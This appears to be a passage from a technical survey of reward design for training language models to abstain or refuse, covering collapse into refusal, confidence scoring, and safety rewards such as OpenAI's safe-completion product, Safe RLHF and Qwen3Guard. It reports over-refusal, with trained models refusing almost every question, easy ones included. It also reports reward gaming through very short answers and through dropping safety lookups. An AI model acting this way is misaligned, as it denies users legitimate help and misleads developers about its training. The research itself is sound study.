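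Training with (1, 0, −1) on factual questions also made Llama abstain on other tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, it abstained on 28.1% of the problems, and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. With KARL, its accuracy was 62.5%.

### Abstentions that score as well as correct answers

A reward can score wrong answers below abstentions without using negative numbers. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 4B and 8B with a verifier that compares the whole response with web documents. The response scores 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" doesn't contradict any document, so the scores for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer are (1, 1, 0).

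As the score for abstaining approaches the score for a correct answer, λ grows without limit. By the break-even rule, a model trained with (1, 1, 0) should abstain whenever it has any doubt, and it gains nothing from answering even when it is certain. Only the KL anchor favours answering. At the anchored optimum, correct answers and abstentions keep their starting ratio because their scores are equal. Wrong answers almost disappear at the low values of β that Chen, Asai and colleagues used. If a model starts with 60% correct answers and 2% abstentions on a familiar question, 97% of its responses at the optimum are correct. If it starts with 1% correct answers and 4% abstentions on an obscure question, 80% of its responses at the optimum are abstentions.

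The results roughly follow this pattern. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the 8B model's wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and it abstained on 55.2% of questions. Its correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%. When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy on both sets was slightly higher than before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

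The verifier also works on longer texts. In biographies, the average number of factual claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. A competing reward that gave partial credit for the share of supported claims also made texts more accurate, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. With the (1, 1, 0) reward, the score was 53.9.

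These results depend on keeping the model close to its starting point. In one comparison with β = 0.001, the model learned to write very short answers, which seldom contradict anything. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. The experiment shows that (1, 1, 0) can work for a limited time under supervision, but it gives little evidence about what happens if training continues.

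### Collapse despite the KL anchor

An anchor doesn't always prevent a model from abandoning answers. Che and colleagues prove that the reward gradient and the anchor's pull can vanish together as a model stops answering. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question, v the log-odds of answering, log(p/(1 − p)), and v₀ the log-odds before training. If q is the chance that the answer is correct, the total push on v is

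$$p(1-p)\big[\,q-(1-q)\lambda-\beta(v-v_0)\,\big]$$

The first two terms in the brackets are the average score of an answer. The last is the pull of the anchor, which grows as v moves away from its starting value. Both are multiplied by p(1 − p), which falls from about 0.11 when the model answers 88% of the time to 0.001 when it answers 0.1% of the time, so both become about a hundred times weaker.

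The anchor weakens as answers become rare because the KL divergence averages over the trained model's own outputs. Making rare answers rarer hardly changes that average, and the divergence stays finite even if the model always abstains. For a model that answered 88% of the time at the start, it would then be log(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With β = 0.001, this lowers the reward by about 0.002 points, which is negligible next to a penalty of several points per wrong answer. The reverse divergence, which averages over the starting model's outputs, would approach infinity as answers disappeared, but developers don't normally use it.

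A vanishing factor alone doesn't make a model abstain on questions it can answer. On an easy question, the brackets are positive, so training still pushes the model towards answering, however weakly. Collapse in Che and colleagues' analysis also requires that answering everything loses points on average, that abstaining is a separate action the model can choose, and that all questions share the same limited signal of confidence. If each question had its own adjustable log-odds, the model would settle close to the right decision on every one.

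The shared signal makes the model less likely to answer easy questions too. Suppose the log-odds of answering are a common offset plus a confidence signal that can add at most 5. Negative scores on hard questions push the offset down. When it reaches −10, even the question on which the model is most confident has log-odds of −5, or a 0.7% chance of being answered. More weight on the confidence signal could reverse this, but that weight grows only with the logarithm of training time. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

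To test this in a complete language model, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from TriviaQA and PopQA with a penalty of 4.5, which makes answering worthwhile above 82% confidence. They chose the questions so that 80% were hard for the model, with 15% to 35% of its answers correct, and 20% were easy, with at least 90% correct. The first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could measure the exact probability that the model would answer. They subtracted the average of the other outputs' scores from each output's score but did not divide by the standard deviation, which avoids the distortion that turns every penalty into an effective penalty of 1.

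In all three runs, the median probability of answering on 500 easy questions held out from training fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer the same questions, 94% to 97% of its answers were correct, so it had stopped answering without losing the knowledge.

A rough calculation shows why collapse raised the score so much. If the model is right on 95% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones, it scores about −2.4 per question by answering everything, 0 by refusing everything, and about 0.15 by answering only the easy questions. Refusing everything therefore achieves nearly all of the possible gain over answering everything.

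In a control run, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept their KL anchor. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was exactly zero on a fixed test batch and the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward gradient at the same step was 108.

They also did one run with the 7B model of the same family. When allowed to abstain before training, this model answered only 51% of the questions it could have answered. The median probability still collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, so a developer who stopped after 5,000 steps would have had a model that refused almost everything. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943 the median recovered to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65 because many easy questions remained unanswered. The theory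 predicts that such a recovery is possible but late.

Che and colleagues see no contradiction with TruthRL, where the models kept answering. TruthRL used λ = 1, so there was no larger penalty for group-relative training to distort, and retrieved documents may have made the questions easy enough that answering scored better on average than abstaining. The argument about difficulty is weaker for the tests without documents. In those tests, models trained with (1, −1, −1), which rarely abstain, were right on only 43% (Llama) and 35% (Qwen) of the CRAG questions, below the 50% needed for answering to average zero. Trained with (1, 0, −1), the same models still answered 55% and 34% of them. If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, a negative average score for answering doesn't always cause a complete collapse. Gao and colleagues' runs collapsed completely at one batch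 size and less severely at larger ones, which also suggests that details outside the theory matter.

The evidence for the mechanism is strong within its setting, mainly because of the control run. But Che and colleagues built the mixture of questions to meet their conditions, used only one family of models and made the model choose with a single token. They have not tested refusals in ordinary sentences, where a model can start to answer and then express doubt.

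### Training a confidence report

Che and colleagues propose to remove abstention from training altogether. The model has to answer every question and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. With Y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

$$\alpha Y+1-(Y-c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a long-established measure of forecasts. Its average is highest when c equals the true chance of being correct, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the average score. The developer introduces abstention only after training, by withholding any answer whose reported confidence is below λ/(1 + λ). Changing the penalty therefore requires a new threshold but no retraining.

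The weight α on correctness has to be greater than 1. Without the correctness term, a model could raise its score by answering less accurately and honestly reporting lower confidence. If it is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence, the Brier part averages 0.79. If its accuracy falls to 10% and it reports 10%, the average rises to 0.91. With α = 2, the totals are 1.39 and 1.11, so the more accurate model scores higher.

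Because the model always answers and always reports a confidence, p(1 − p) no longer multiplies the gradient. In the simulations, with λ = 4.5 and a strong confidence signal, the best possible policy answered 46.9% of questions. The model trained with the penalty answered none, and the model trained to report its confidence answered 44.2%.

In the language-model experiments with α = 2, the share of questions on which the 1.5B model's confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The average squared error of its confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22, not much better than the 0.25 it would get by always reporting 50%. In the single 7B run, 98% of questions cleared the threshold, accuracy was 94% and the squared error was 0.05. A small added network estimated confidence from each model's internal state. Che and colleagues did not test confidence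 that the model states in words, and they cite evidence that stated confidence tracks how committed a model is to an answer more closely than whether the answer is correct.

Damani, Puri and colleagues had already combined a reward for correctness with a Brier score in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Che and colleagues credit them with proving that the best policy under this objective is both accurate and calibrated, meaning that its reported confidence matches its actual accuracy. Che and colleagues add the requirement on α and explain why a penalty on a separate choice to answer can fail where this method works.

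### From wrong answers to harmful ones

The risk of collapse probably carries over to safety training, where answering everything can easily lose points on average. Suppose half of the prompts are provocations, on which 60% of answers would be harmful, and the other half are harmless prompts, on which 1% would be. At λ = 9, answering everything scores about −2 per prompt, so the provocations could lower the answer rate on harmless prompts too. This effect is probably weaker than with factual questions, because the wording of a provocation often shows that it is one, while the wording of a factual question doesn't show whether the model knows the answer.

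Harm is harder to grade than correctness. Che and colleagues' program had a list of correct answers, but a manual check of 3,600 graded answers showed that it still made mistakes. On hard questions, 5% to 13% of all answers were correct but rejected by the program, mostly because they used other names, longer phrasing or another language. With the penalty of 4.5, these errors lowered the average score on those questions by about 0.4 to 0.6 points. The program almost never accepted a wrong answer. A harm grader has no such list and can err in both directions. Che and colleagues limit their claims to grading by a program.

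Another difference is that all of these experiments give every wrong answer the same score, whether the error is in a film's release date or the dose of a medicine. Kalai and colleagues note that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because it depends on the problem, the application and the users. They can avoid the difficulty by stating an arbitrary target in the prompt. By contrast, a developer who trains a model not to assist with weapons has to decide how large the penalty for that harm should be.

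An abstention is also never the best possible response to a factual question that has an answer, because a model that knew more could give the answer. But refusal is the best response to some requests, however capable the model is. KARL's test for when to reward abstaining would fail for these requests. Under that test, one successful answer in a group means the model should answer, but one successful set of instructions for a nerve agent shows only that the model is dangerous. The confidence report has a similar problem because it requires the model to answer every question during training. The developer would have to make the model produce harmful answers to teach it to estimate the risk.

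## Rewards that give harmful output zero

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also published the reward used in the model's safety training. That reward is zero for a severely harmful answer. OpenAI's older method, refusal training, rewarded a model for refusing when it should, so the model mostly learned to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The new method, safe-completion training, scores the answer itself, so a model that gets an ambiguous question about fireworks can earn a reward by giving the harmless part of the answer.

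### Helpfulness times safety

Two reward models read the prompt and the final answer. One gives a safety score s, which is 1 for an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for a borderline violation of low severity. The other gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$\text{reward}=h\cdot s$$

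Yuan and colleagues count an answer as helpful if it does what the user asked or if it helps indirectly, for example by offering safe alternatives or clearly explaining why the model is refusing. The same score covers both kinds of help, so a constructive refusal can earn a good reward when no direct answer would be safe.

Yuan and colleagues don't publish scores for typical outputs, but their evaluation grades helpfulness from 1 to 4. A bare refusal gets 1, general safety advice gets 2, a partial answer or a useful alternative gets 3, and a full answer gets 4. The table's values are a guess at the training reward, made by spacing these grades evenly between 0 and 1.

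| Output | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, within policy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial answer, within policy | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Partial answer with a borderline violation | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Constructive refusal with useful alternatives | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Constructive refusal with safety advice only | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Severe violation | any | 0 | 0 |

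The severe violation ties with the bare refusal, and both kinds of constructive refusal score higher. The tie depends on the bare refusal getting no credit. If the helpfulness model gave the refusal 0.1, the severe violation would score 0.1 lower.

The model's incentive to avoid harm therefore comes from the reward for constructive refusals. If a refusal scores r, answering has the higher expected reward whenever the risk of a severe violation is below 1 − r. That threshold is 100% when the only alternative is a bare refusal, 67% for a refusal with safety advice and 33% for one with useful alternatives. For the model to refuse at a 2% risk, a refusal would have to score 0.98, and a full answer would then earn almost no extra reward.

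Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores also rewards some rule-breaking. A full answer with a safety score of 0.7 scores 0.70, more than the 0.67 for a partial answer within the policy. OpenAI describes its aim as being as helpful as possible within the limits of the policy, but multiplication lets the model trade a little safety for enough extra helpfulness.

With a KL anchor, outputs with equal scores keep their starting ratio. Suppose a model's initial responses to a malicious request are 60% bare refusals, 30% severe violations and 10% constructive refusals that offer alternatives. At β = 0.1, constructive refusals make up 98.9% of responses at the optimum, and bare refusals still outnumber severe violations two to one because the two score the same. If only 0.1% of the initial responses are constructive and the rest have the same two-to-one ratio, severe violations still make up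 19% at the optimum. A smaller β would in theory remove nearly all of them, but the model has to produce a constructive refusal before training can reinforce it.

OpenAI's method reduces this risk with supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. A reasoning model reads the relevant policy and writes examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. A judge model removes the unsafe examples, and the model in training learns from the rest without seeing the policy text in its prompt. The model can therefore write constructive refusals by the time reinforcement learning begins. Yuan and colleagues don't name the reinforcement learning algorithm or mention a KL anchor.

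### Safe completion against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had a set-up similar to OpenAI's o4-mini and shared the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, but one got refusal training and the other safe-completion training. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in their data, architecture and general ability. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

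In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. Helpfulness rose by more than one point out of four on malicious prompts and slightly on the other two types. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

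The helpfulness gain on malicious prompts mainly confirms that the model learned what OpenAI trained it to do. The grader counts only safe answers and gives a bare refusal the lowest grade, while a refusal with alternatives can get a 3. A model rewarded for offering alternatives will therefore do well on this scale.

A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological risks, including some that only look dangerous. The controlled models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful (11.0% and 3.7%, respectively), compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the gap is even wider as a share of all answers.

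Three to five human reviewers compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They used their own judgement of what was safe, so this check doesn't depend on OpenAI's graders or policy.

| Human judgement | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Answer is the more helpful one | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

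The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe, the lowest of four ratings, fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together.

In the controlled pair, however, the automatic grader rated the safe-completion model's answers slightly less safe than the other model's on malicious prompts about illicit activities. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures are probably mild, since the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were generally less severe. The reward could produce this pattern because it scores a mildly unsafe but somewhat useful answer higher than a bare refusal.

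None of these experiments isolates the effect of scoring harm at zero. Even the controlled comparison changed the whole safety-training method. The new method used different examples in supervised fine-tuning, judged answers instead of requests, and gave credit for indirect help. Yuan and colleagues also do not say that the refusal-trained models received negative scores for harm, so the comparison may not involve negative scores at all. A direct test would keep the examples and both reward models and change only the score for a severe violation, say from 0 to −1.

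### OpenAI's models after GPT-5

OpenAI used safe-completion training for both the reasoning and the chat versions of GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model's safety measures as similar to those of its predecessors. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still reports results under the heading "Safe Completions". Those results give the share of responses and actions that the safety policies allow. This pass-or-fail measure doesn't show how responses and actions were scored in training.

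OpenAI did change something in the grading for GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) credits the model's better alignment partly to how the model was graded during reinforcement learning. The overview also says that OpenAI trained the model to refuse more dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as high-risk. A developer could do this without changing the formula, by applying a stricter policy when computing s for those users.

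The system card also says that training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. This may mean negative scores, but OpenAI used the same verb for the 2025 reward, which never goes below zero. It is unclear from these statements whether GPT-6 Astra's training still multiplies helpfulness by safety.

OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) also tried rewarding good character more directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, they mixed ordinary training with a small share of conversations that test traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The resulting model outperformed a comparison model on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and harmful advice. Their summary describes the traits but not the scores given to good and bad answers.

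### Component scores that add up

Academic groups have published zero floors in more detail. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, train a model to look up safety rules with a tool when it thinks a request might be dangerous. The reward adds a safety score and a compliance score, subtracts 0.4 for each faulty lookup, and multiplies the result by two factors that check for invented lookups and for format errors. Harmful prompts can earn only the safety score. "Sensitive" prompts are harmless but sound dangerous, and they can earn both. With no faults, the parts give these totals:

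| Prompt and output | Safety score | Compliance score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, safe answer or refusal | 1.5 | – | 1.5 |
| Harmful prompt, unsafe answer | 0 | – | 0 |
| Sensitive prompt, safe help | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sensitive prompt, refusal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sensitive prompt, unsafe help | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

The last row is uncertain because Wang and colleagues don't say whether an unsafe answer can count as compliance. If it can, an unsafe answer scores twice as much as a refusal on these prompts. Otherwise, the scores (1.5, 0.5, 0) correspond to a penalty λ of 0.5, and answering has a higher expected score than refusing when the risk of harm is below 67%. Faulty lookups produce the lowest totals, since an unsafe answer scores −0.4 after one faulty lookup and 0 without a lookup.

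Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples of good behaviour and then used reinforcement learning, with eight outputs per prompt and no KL anchor. Their own version of GRPO gives more weight to whichever behaviour, looking up rules or answering directly, is rarer in a group. For Qwen3-4B, the average results were:

| Stage | Safe on harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
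|---|---|---|
| Before training, without the lookup tool | 65.7% | 6.0% |
| Before training, with the lookup tool | 92.8% | 23.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 96.0% | 16.3% |
| After GRPO | 99.1% | 4.4% |
| After reweighted GRPO | 98.9% | 6.0% |

Most of the safety gain came from the lookup tool and the instructions for using it, which also made the untrained model refuse far more harmless prompts. Fine-tuning on the examples raised safety by about three points and reduced over-refusal somewhat, and reinforcement learning then brought over-refusal back to about its original level. This last drop is consistent with the scoring, which gives safe help three times the score of a refusal on sensitive prompts. When the researchers used reinforcement learning without the examples or the lookup tool, safety was more than 10 percentage points lower at all three model sizes. Scoring harmful output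 zero apparently works only if the model already gives safe answers, although this comparison changed more than one thing. The absolute figures may also overstate the method's performance, because the same guard model, Qwen3-Guard, scored the outputs in training and in the tests.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the reward when the model looked up rules on sensitive prompts, hoping that it would do so only when necessary. Within 50 steps, the model had stopped looking up rules on these prompts altogether. The rescaling in group-relative training helps explain why such a small deduction had this effect, because it magnifies a difference of 0.1 when the outputs in a group are otherwise equally good.

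Other rewards that give harmful output zero differ mostly in how they score refusals. *Self-ReSET* (2026) gives a reward of 1 to any safe answer to a harmful prompt, including a refusal, and to any safe answer to a benign prompt that isn't a refusal. Everything else scores 0, so a refusal scores the same as harmful output only when the prompt is benign. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a safety reward equal to the probability that a guard model assigns to "safe". Harmful output then scores close to 0 and a bare refusal close to 1, so a helpful answer can't score much higher on safety than a refusal.

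### Vetoes and gates

Some rewards use a rubric, a list of checks whose points add up. Suppose a rubric has ten checks worth 0.1 each, and one requires the answer to leave out working instructions for a weapon. An answer that fails only this check scores 0.9. A designer can give the failure negative points, or make the check a veto that sets the whole score to zero. The veto works like OpenAI's method of multiplying by a safety score, if that score could only be 0 or 1.

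Wang and colleagues give zero reward to any answer in which the model falsely claims to have consulted the rules, however safe and helpful the rest of the answer is. *RUBAS* (2026), which applies rubrics to AI agents, similarly overrides the rubric score for runs that hit the length limit. These runs get −0.5 because a grader can't reliably judge an unfinished run.

A single unreliable veto can give good answers a score of zero, and errors add up across vetoes. If a rubric has five vetoes and each wrongly fails 2% of good answers, independently of the others, 9.6% of good answers lose their entire score. If the five were ordinary checks worth 0.1 points each, the same mistakes would lower the average score of good answers by only 0.01 points.

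A gate gives part of the reward only if the output meets some condition. In *AUDITPLAN* (2026), the model writes a plan for handling the request before it answers, and a safe answer earns its reward only if the plan is correct. A safe answer with the wrong plan gets a penalty, which stops the model from earning easy rewards by refusing everything. An unsafe answer after a correct plan gets the strongest penalty. A malformed plan gets a base reward of zero, which is higher than a penalty, so a separate term for correct formatting has to keep the model from escaping penalties by writing plans the grader can't parse.

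### Bounded scores and the missing gap

The best argument for multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores is that extra helpfulness then doesn't raise the reward for a severely harmful answer. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) instead uses a weighted sum to train text-and-image models to ask for clarification when a request could be dangerous. Because the scores are added, an unsafe answer that gets 0 for safety can still get points for helpfulness, so a more detailed harmful answer may score higher than a vague one.

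But the sum, unlike the product, separates harm from refusal. With weights w_s on safety and w_h on helpfulness, and leaving out the paper's smaller terms, a good answer gets w_s + w_h, a bare refusal gets w_s, and a harmful answer that the judge finds fully helpful gets w_h. Answering has the higher expected reward when the risk of harm is below w_h/w_s. If safety has ten times the weight of helpfulness, the threshold is 10%, the same as for a signed reward with λ = 9, although none of these three rewards is negative. The weights need to be chosen carefully, because when the paper's penalty for over-refusal was about as large as the weight on safety, the model alternated between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests.

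A floor at zero also makes false flags on safe answers less damaging to training. If the safety model wrongly gives 5% of full answers a zero, a full answer averages 0.95 under OpenAI's product reward, well above the 0.67 for a constructive refusal. Refusing would score higher only if the false-flag rate exceeded about 33%. Under a signed reward with λ = 19 and refusals at zero, a 5% rate is enough to make answering score no better on average than refusing.

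As with any zero floor, a bare refusal scores lower on average than harmful output if the safety model misses any violations. A constructive refusal, at 0.67, still scores higher as long as the safety model catches at least a third of violations, even if the missed ones earn full marks. The tie at zero is therefore dangerous only when the model can't write a good refusal.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) objects to equal low scores in reasoning problems because they treat a wrong answer and a refusal as equally bad. Its reward gives a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. Because the model seldom refuses by itself, the method also adds a copy of each failed attempt, changed to end in a refusal, to the training batch. If both versions scored zero, comparing them would teach the model nothing.

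The floor also limits how much severity can matter, because a harmful answer can lose at most the point that a perfect answer would have earned. OpenAI's safety score separates borderline violations from definite ones, which may partly explain why GPT-5's unsafe answers were milder. But the score can't fall below zero, so a definite but minor violation gets the same score as a recipe for a nerve agent.

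A developer can keep the advantage of multiplication without letting harmful answers tie with bare refusals. *SafeSearch* (2025), which trains models that search the web before answering, scores safe answers by their helpfulness and gives unsafe ones a fixed negative score. Adding detail still doesn't raise a harmful answer's score, and the scores for final answers are still bounded, but a bare refusal now scores higher than a harmful answer because it gets zero. However, a safe answer that the grader wrongly flags loses more reward, and the loss grows with the size of the negative score.

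## Rewards that give harmful output a negative score

Most designs that score harmful output below a refusal subtract a separate measure of harm from a helpfulness score, whereas OpenAI's safe-completion reward multiplies its terms. The designer has to decide how to measure harm, where to set the measure's zero point, and how much helpfulness a given amount of harm can cancel.

### A cost model with a learned zero

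In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used human judgements to train two scoring models. Crowdworkers labelled an answer harmless if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violations, and harmful otherwise. They also ranked answers to the same prompt by helpfulness and, separately, by harmlessness. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model, R, on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model, C, on the harmlessness rankings and the labels. C gives higher scores to more harmful answers.

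R learned only from comparisons, so it has no natural zero. The labels give C one. For a pair in which y₁ is more harmful than y₂, the cost model's training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2)\big)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the Bradley-Terry comparison. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. Dai and colleagues interpret them as comparisons with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the boundary and costs 0. An answer with a cost of 2 has an 88% chance of counting as more harmful than the imaginary one, and an answer with a cost of −3 has a 5% chance.

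In the first round of training, the cost model gave 95.6% of test answers a score with the correct sign. This fell to about 85% in the next two rounds, which included prompts that researchers had written to provoke the model. Its choice of the more harmful of two answers matched the crowdworkers' choice only 74–76% of the time.

The aim is to maximise average helpfulness while keeping harm within a limit. Ideally every answer would cost at most zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limit the average:

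$$J_C=\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0$$

The limit on the average cost is −d, which was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Individual answers can still exceed the limit. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +9 average zero.

To enforce the limit, the algorithm maximises R − λC and adjusts λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, as training proceeds. Because λ multiplies a cost that varies, an answer with a cost of 2 loses 2λ points, and one with a cost of −2 gains 2λ. After each step the multiplier changes according to

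$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

where α is a step size. In the first round λ started at 1 and α was 0.01, so an average cost 2 points above the limit would raise λ by about 2% in one update. When the average is below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

Adding a constant to every cost would not change which answers score best at a given λ, but it would change J_C, which determines whether the penalty grows or shrinks. The choice of zero point in the cost model therefore affects training through the size of the penalty. A refusal, the neutral outcome, is usually harmless, so it has a negative cost rather than zero and earns some credit for safety.

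The algorithm keeps the changing penalty from destabilizing training by dividing the combined objective by 1 + λ and splitting the KL penalty equally between the reward and the cost. At λ = 9, helpfulness has 10% of the weight and harm 90%. After the division, the KL penalty has a weight of β/2 for any value of λ.

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gave harmful answers to 53.1% of their test prompts. After three rounds of training, that share fell to 2.5%. Human raters also found the final model more helpful, so it had not become safe just by refusing. Each round added new prompts and labels, so these figures measure the effect of the whole procedure.

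A separate test compares the adjustable penalty with seven fixed ones between 0.01 and 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 5 and above reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below reduced harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of the adjustable penalty. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the value where the multiplier settles should have the same optimum. The adjustable penalty may therefore have done better because the multiplier changed during training, or because it settled on a good value between the seven tested.

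Later work mostly changes the limit on cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model satisfies its constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average. This could rule out occasional high-cost outputs that a limit on the average allows. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the original multiplier update to models that also take images as input, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

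### Rule scores fitted to a ranking

OpenAI's rule-based rewards have no cost model. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, add a weighted sum of simple checks to the score from a helpfulness reward model:

$$R_{\text{tot}}=R_{\text{helpful}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Each φ is the probability a grader model assigns to a statement about the output, for example that it contains a short apology, criticises the user or complies with at least part of the request. The weights w can be positive or negative.

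In this scheme, a refusal has no fixed neutral score because the right behaviour depends on the request. If a user asks for malware, the ideal output is a brief apology and a refusal, a refusal with a lecture is worse, and the malware is worst. If a user asks the model to classify a hateful text, the ideal output is the classification, and a refusal is unacceptable.

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four outputs for each prompt. For a request that the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one output with the disallowed content. For each pair in which one output should rank above the other, the fit minimises

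$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse})-R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\big)$$

The loss is zero once the better output leads by at least one point. If the helpfulness model gives the malware 2 points more than the ideal refusal, the rule scores have to favour the refusal by at least 3 points for the loss to reach zero. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the fit determines the order of the outputs and the gaps between them but does not determine where zero falls.

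In human evaluations, the model trained with rule scores produced disallowed content in 2.7% of cases and refused 3.0% of safe requests. A model trained only for helpfulness produced disallowed content in 6.4% of cases and refused 1.9% of safe requests. A model trained on human safety rankings never produced disallowed content, but it refused 15.3% of safe requests.

That last model was a second attempt, after the first refused every safe request in the test. Only a third of the data for safe prompts contained a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model gave refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues fixed this by adding a low-ranked refusal to all the data for safe prompts. The gap between the scores for helpful answers and refusals determines how cautious a model becomes, and here it depended on which outputs the annotators had happened to collect.

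Mu and colleagues also tried weights set by hand. An ideal output got 1, an acceptable one with flaws in style got 1/3, unacceptable and illogical ones each got −1/3, and one with disallowed content got −1. They normalised the probabilities of these five classes to sum to one, so adding 1 to every weight would raise every total by 1 and remove the negative weights without changing the ranking. Multiplying the weights by ten would increase their influence relative to the helpfulness score, which stays the same size.

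| Weights for the rule scores | Disallowed content | Refusals of safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Set by hand | 3.8% | 9.7% |
| Set by hand, times ten | 1.4% | 12.3% |

The paper's table of raw results swaps the headings for these two measures, which contradicts its text. These figures come from a smaller model than the one used in the human evaluations. Multiplying the weights by ten also multiplied the penalty for refusing safe requests, yet such refusals did not become rarer. The increase from 9.7% to 12.3% is small enough to be noise.

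### Ceilings for unsafe answers and refusals

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives the exact values for a reward that can be positive or negative. Qwen3Guard is a guard model that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. The team tested it as a source of rewards for Qwen3-4B, a small model that can answer with or without written reasoning.

The first version uses only the guard. An output scores 1 if the guard labels both the reasoning and the final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A refusal counts as safe, so the scores for good help, refusal and harm are (1, 1, 0). Under the break-even rule, a model with these scores should refuse whenever there is any risk. All the training prompts came from the harmful and adversarial parts of a public dataset, so nearly all of them carried some risk. Refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6% in the mode without reasoning.

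The second version, the hybrid reward, adds a helpfulness score h from another model, WorldPM:

$$r=\begin{cases}\min(-10,\,h)&\text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,\,h)&\text{if the answer is a refusal}\\ h&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The numbers −10 and −5 are maximum scores. An unsafe answer gets −10, or less if its helpfulness score, h, is already below that. Once h is above −10, adding detail to a harmful answer therefore doesn't raise its score. The report doesn't make clear whether "controversial" text counts as unsafe in this formula, as it did in the first version.

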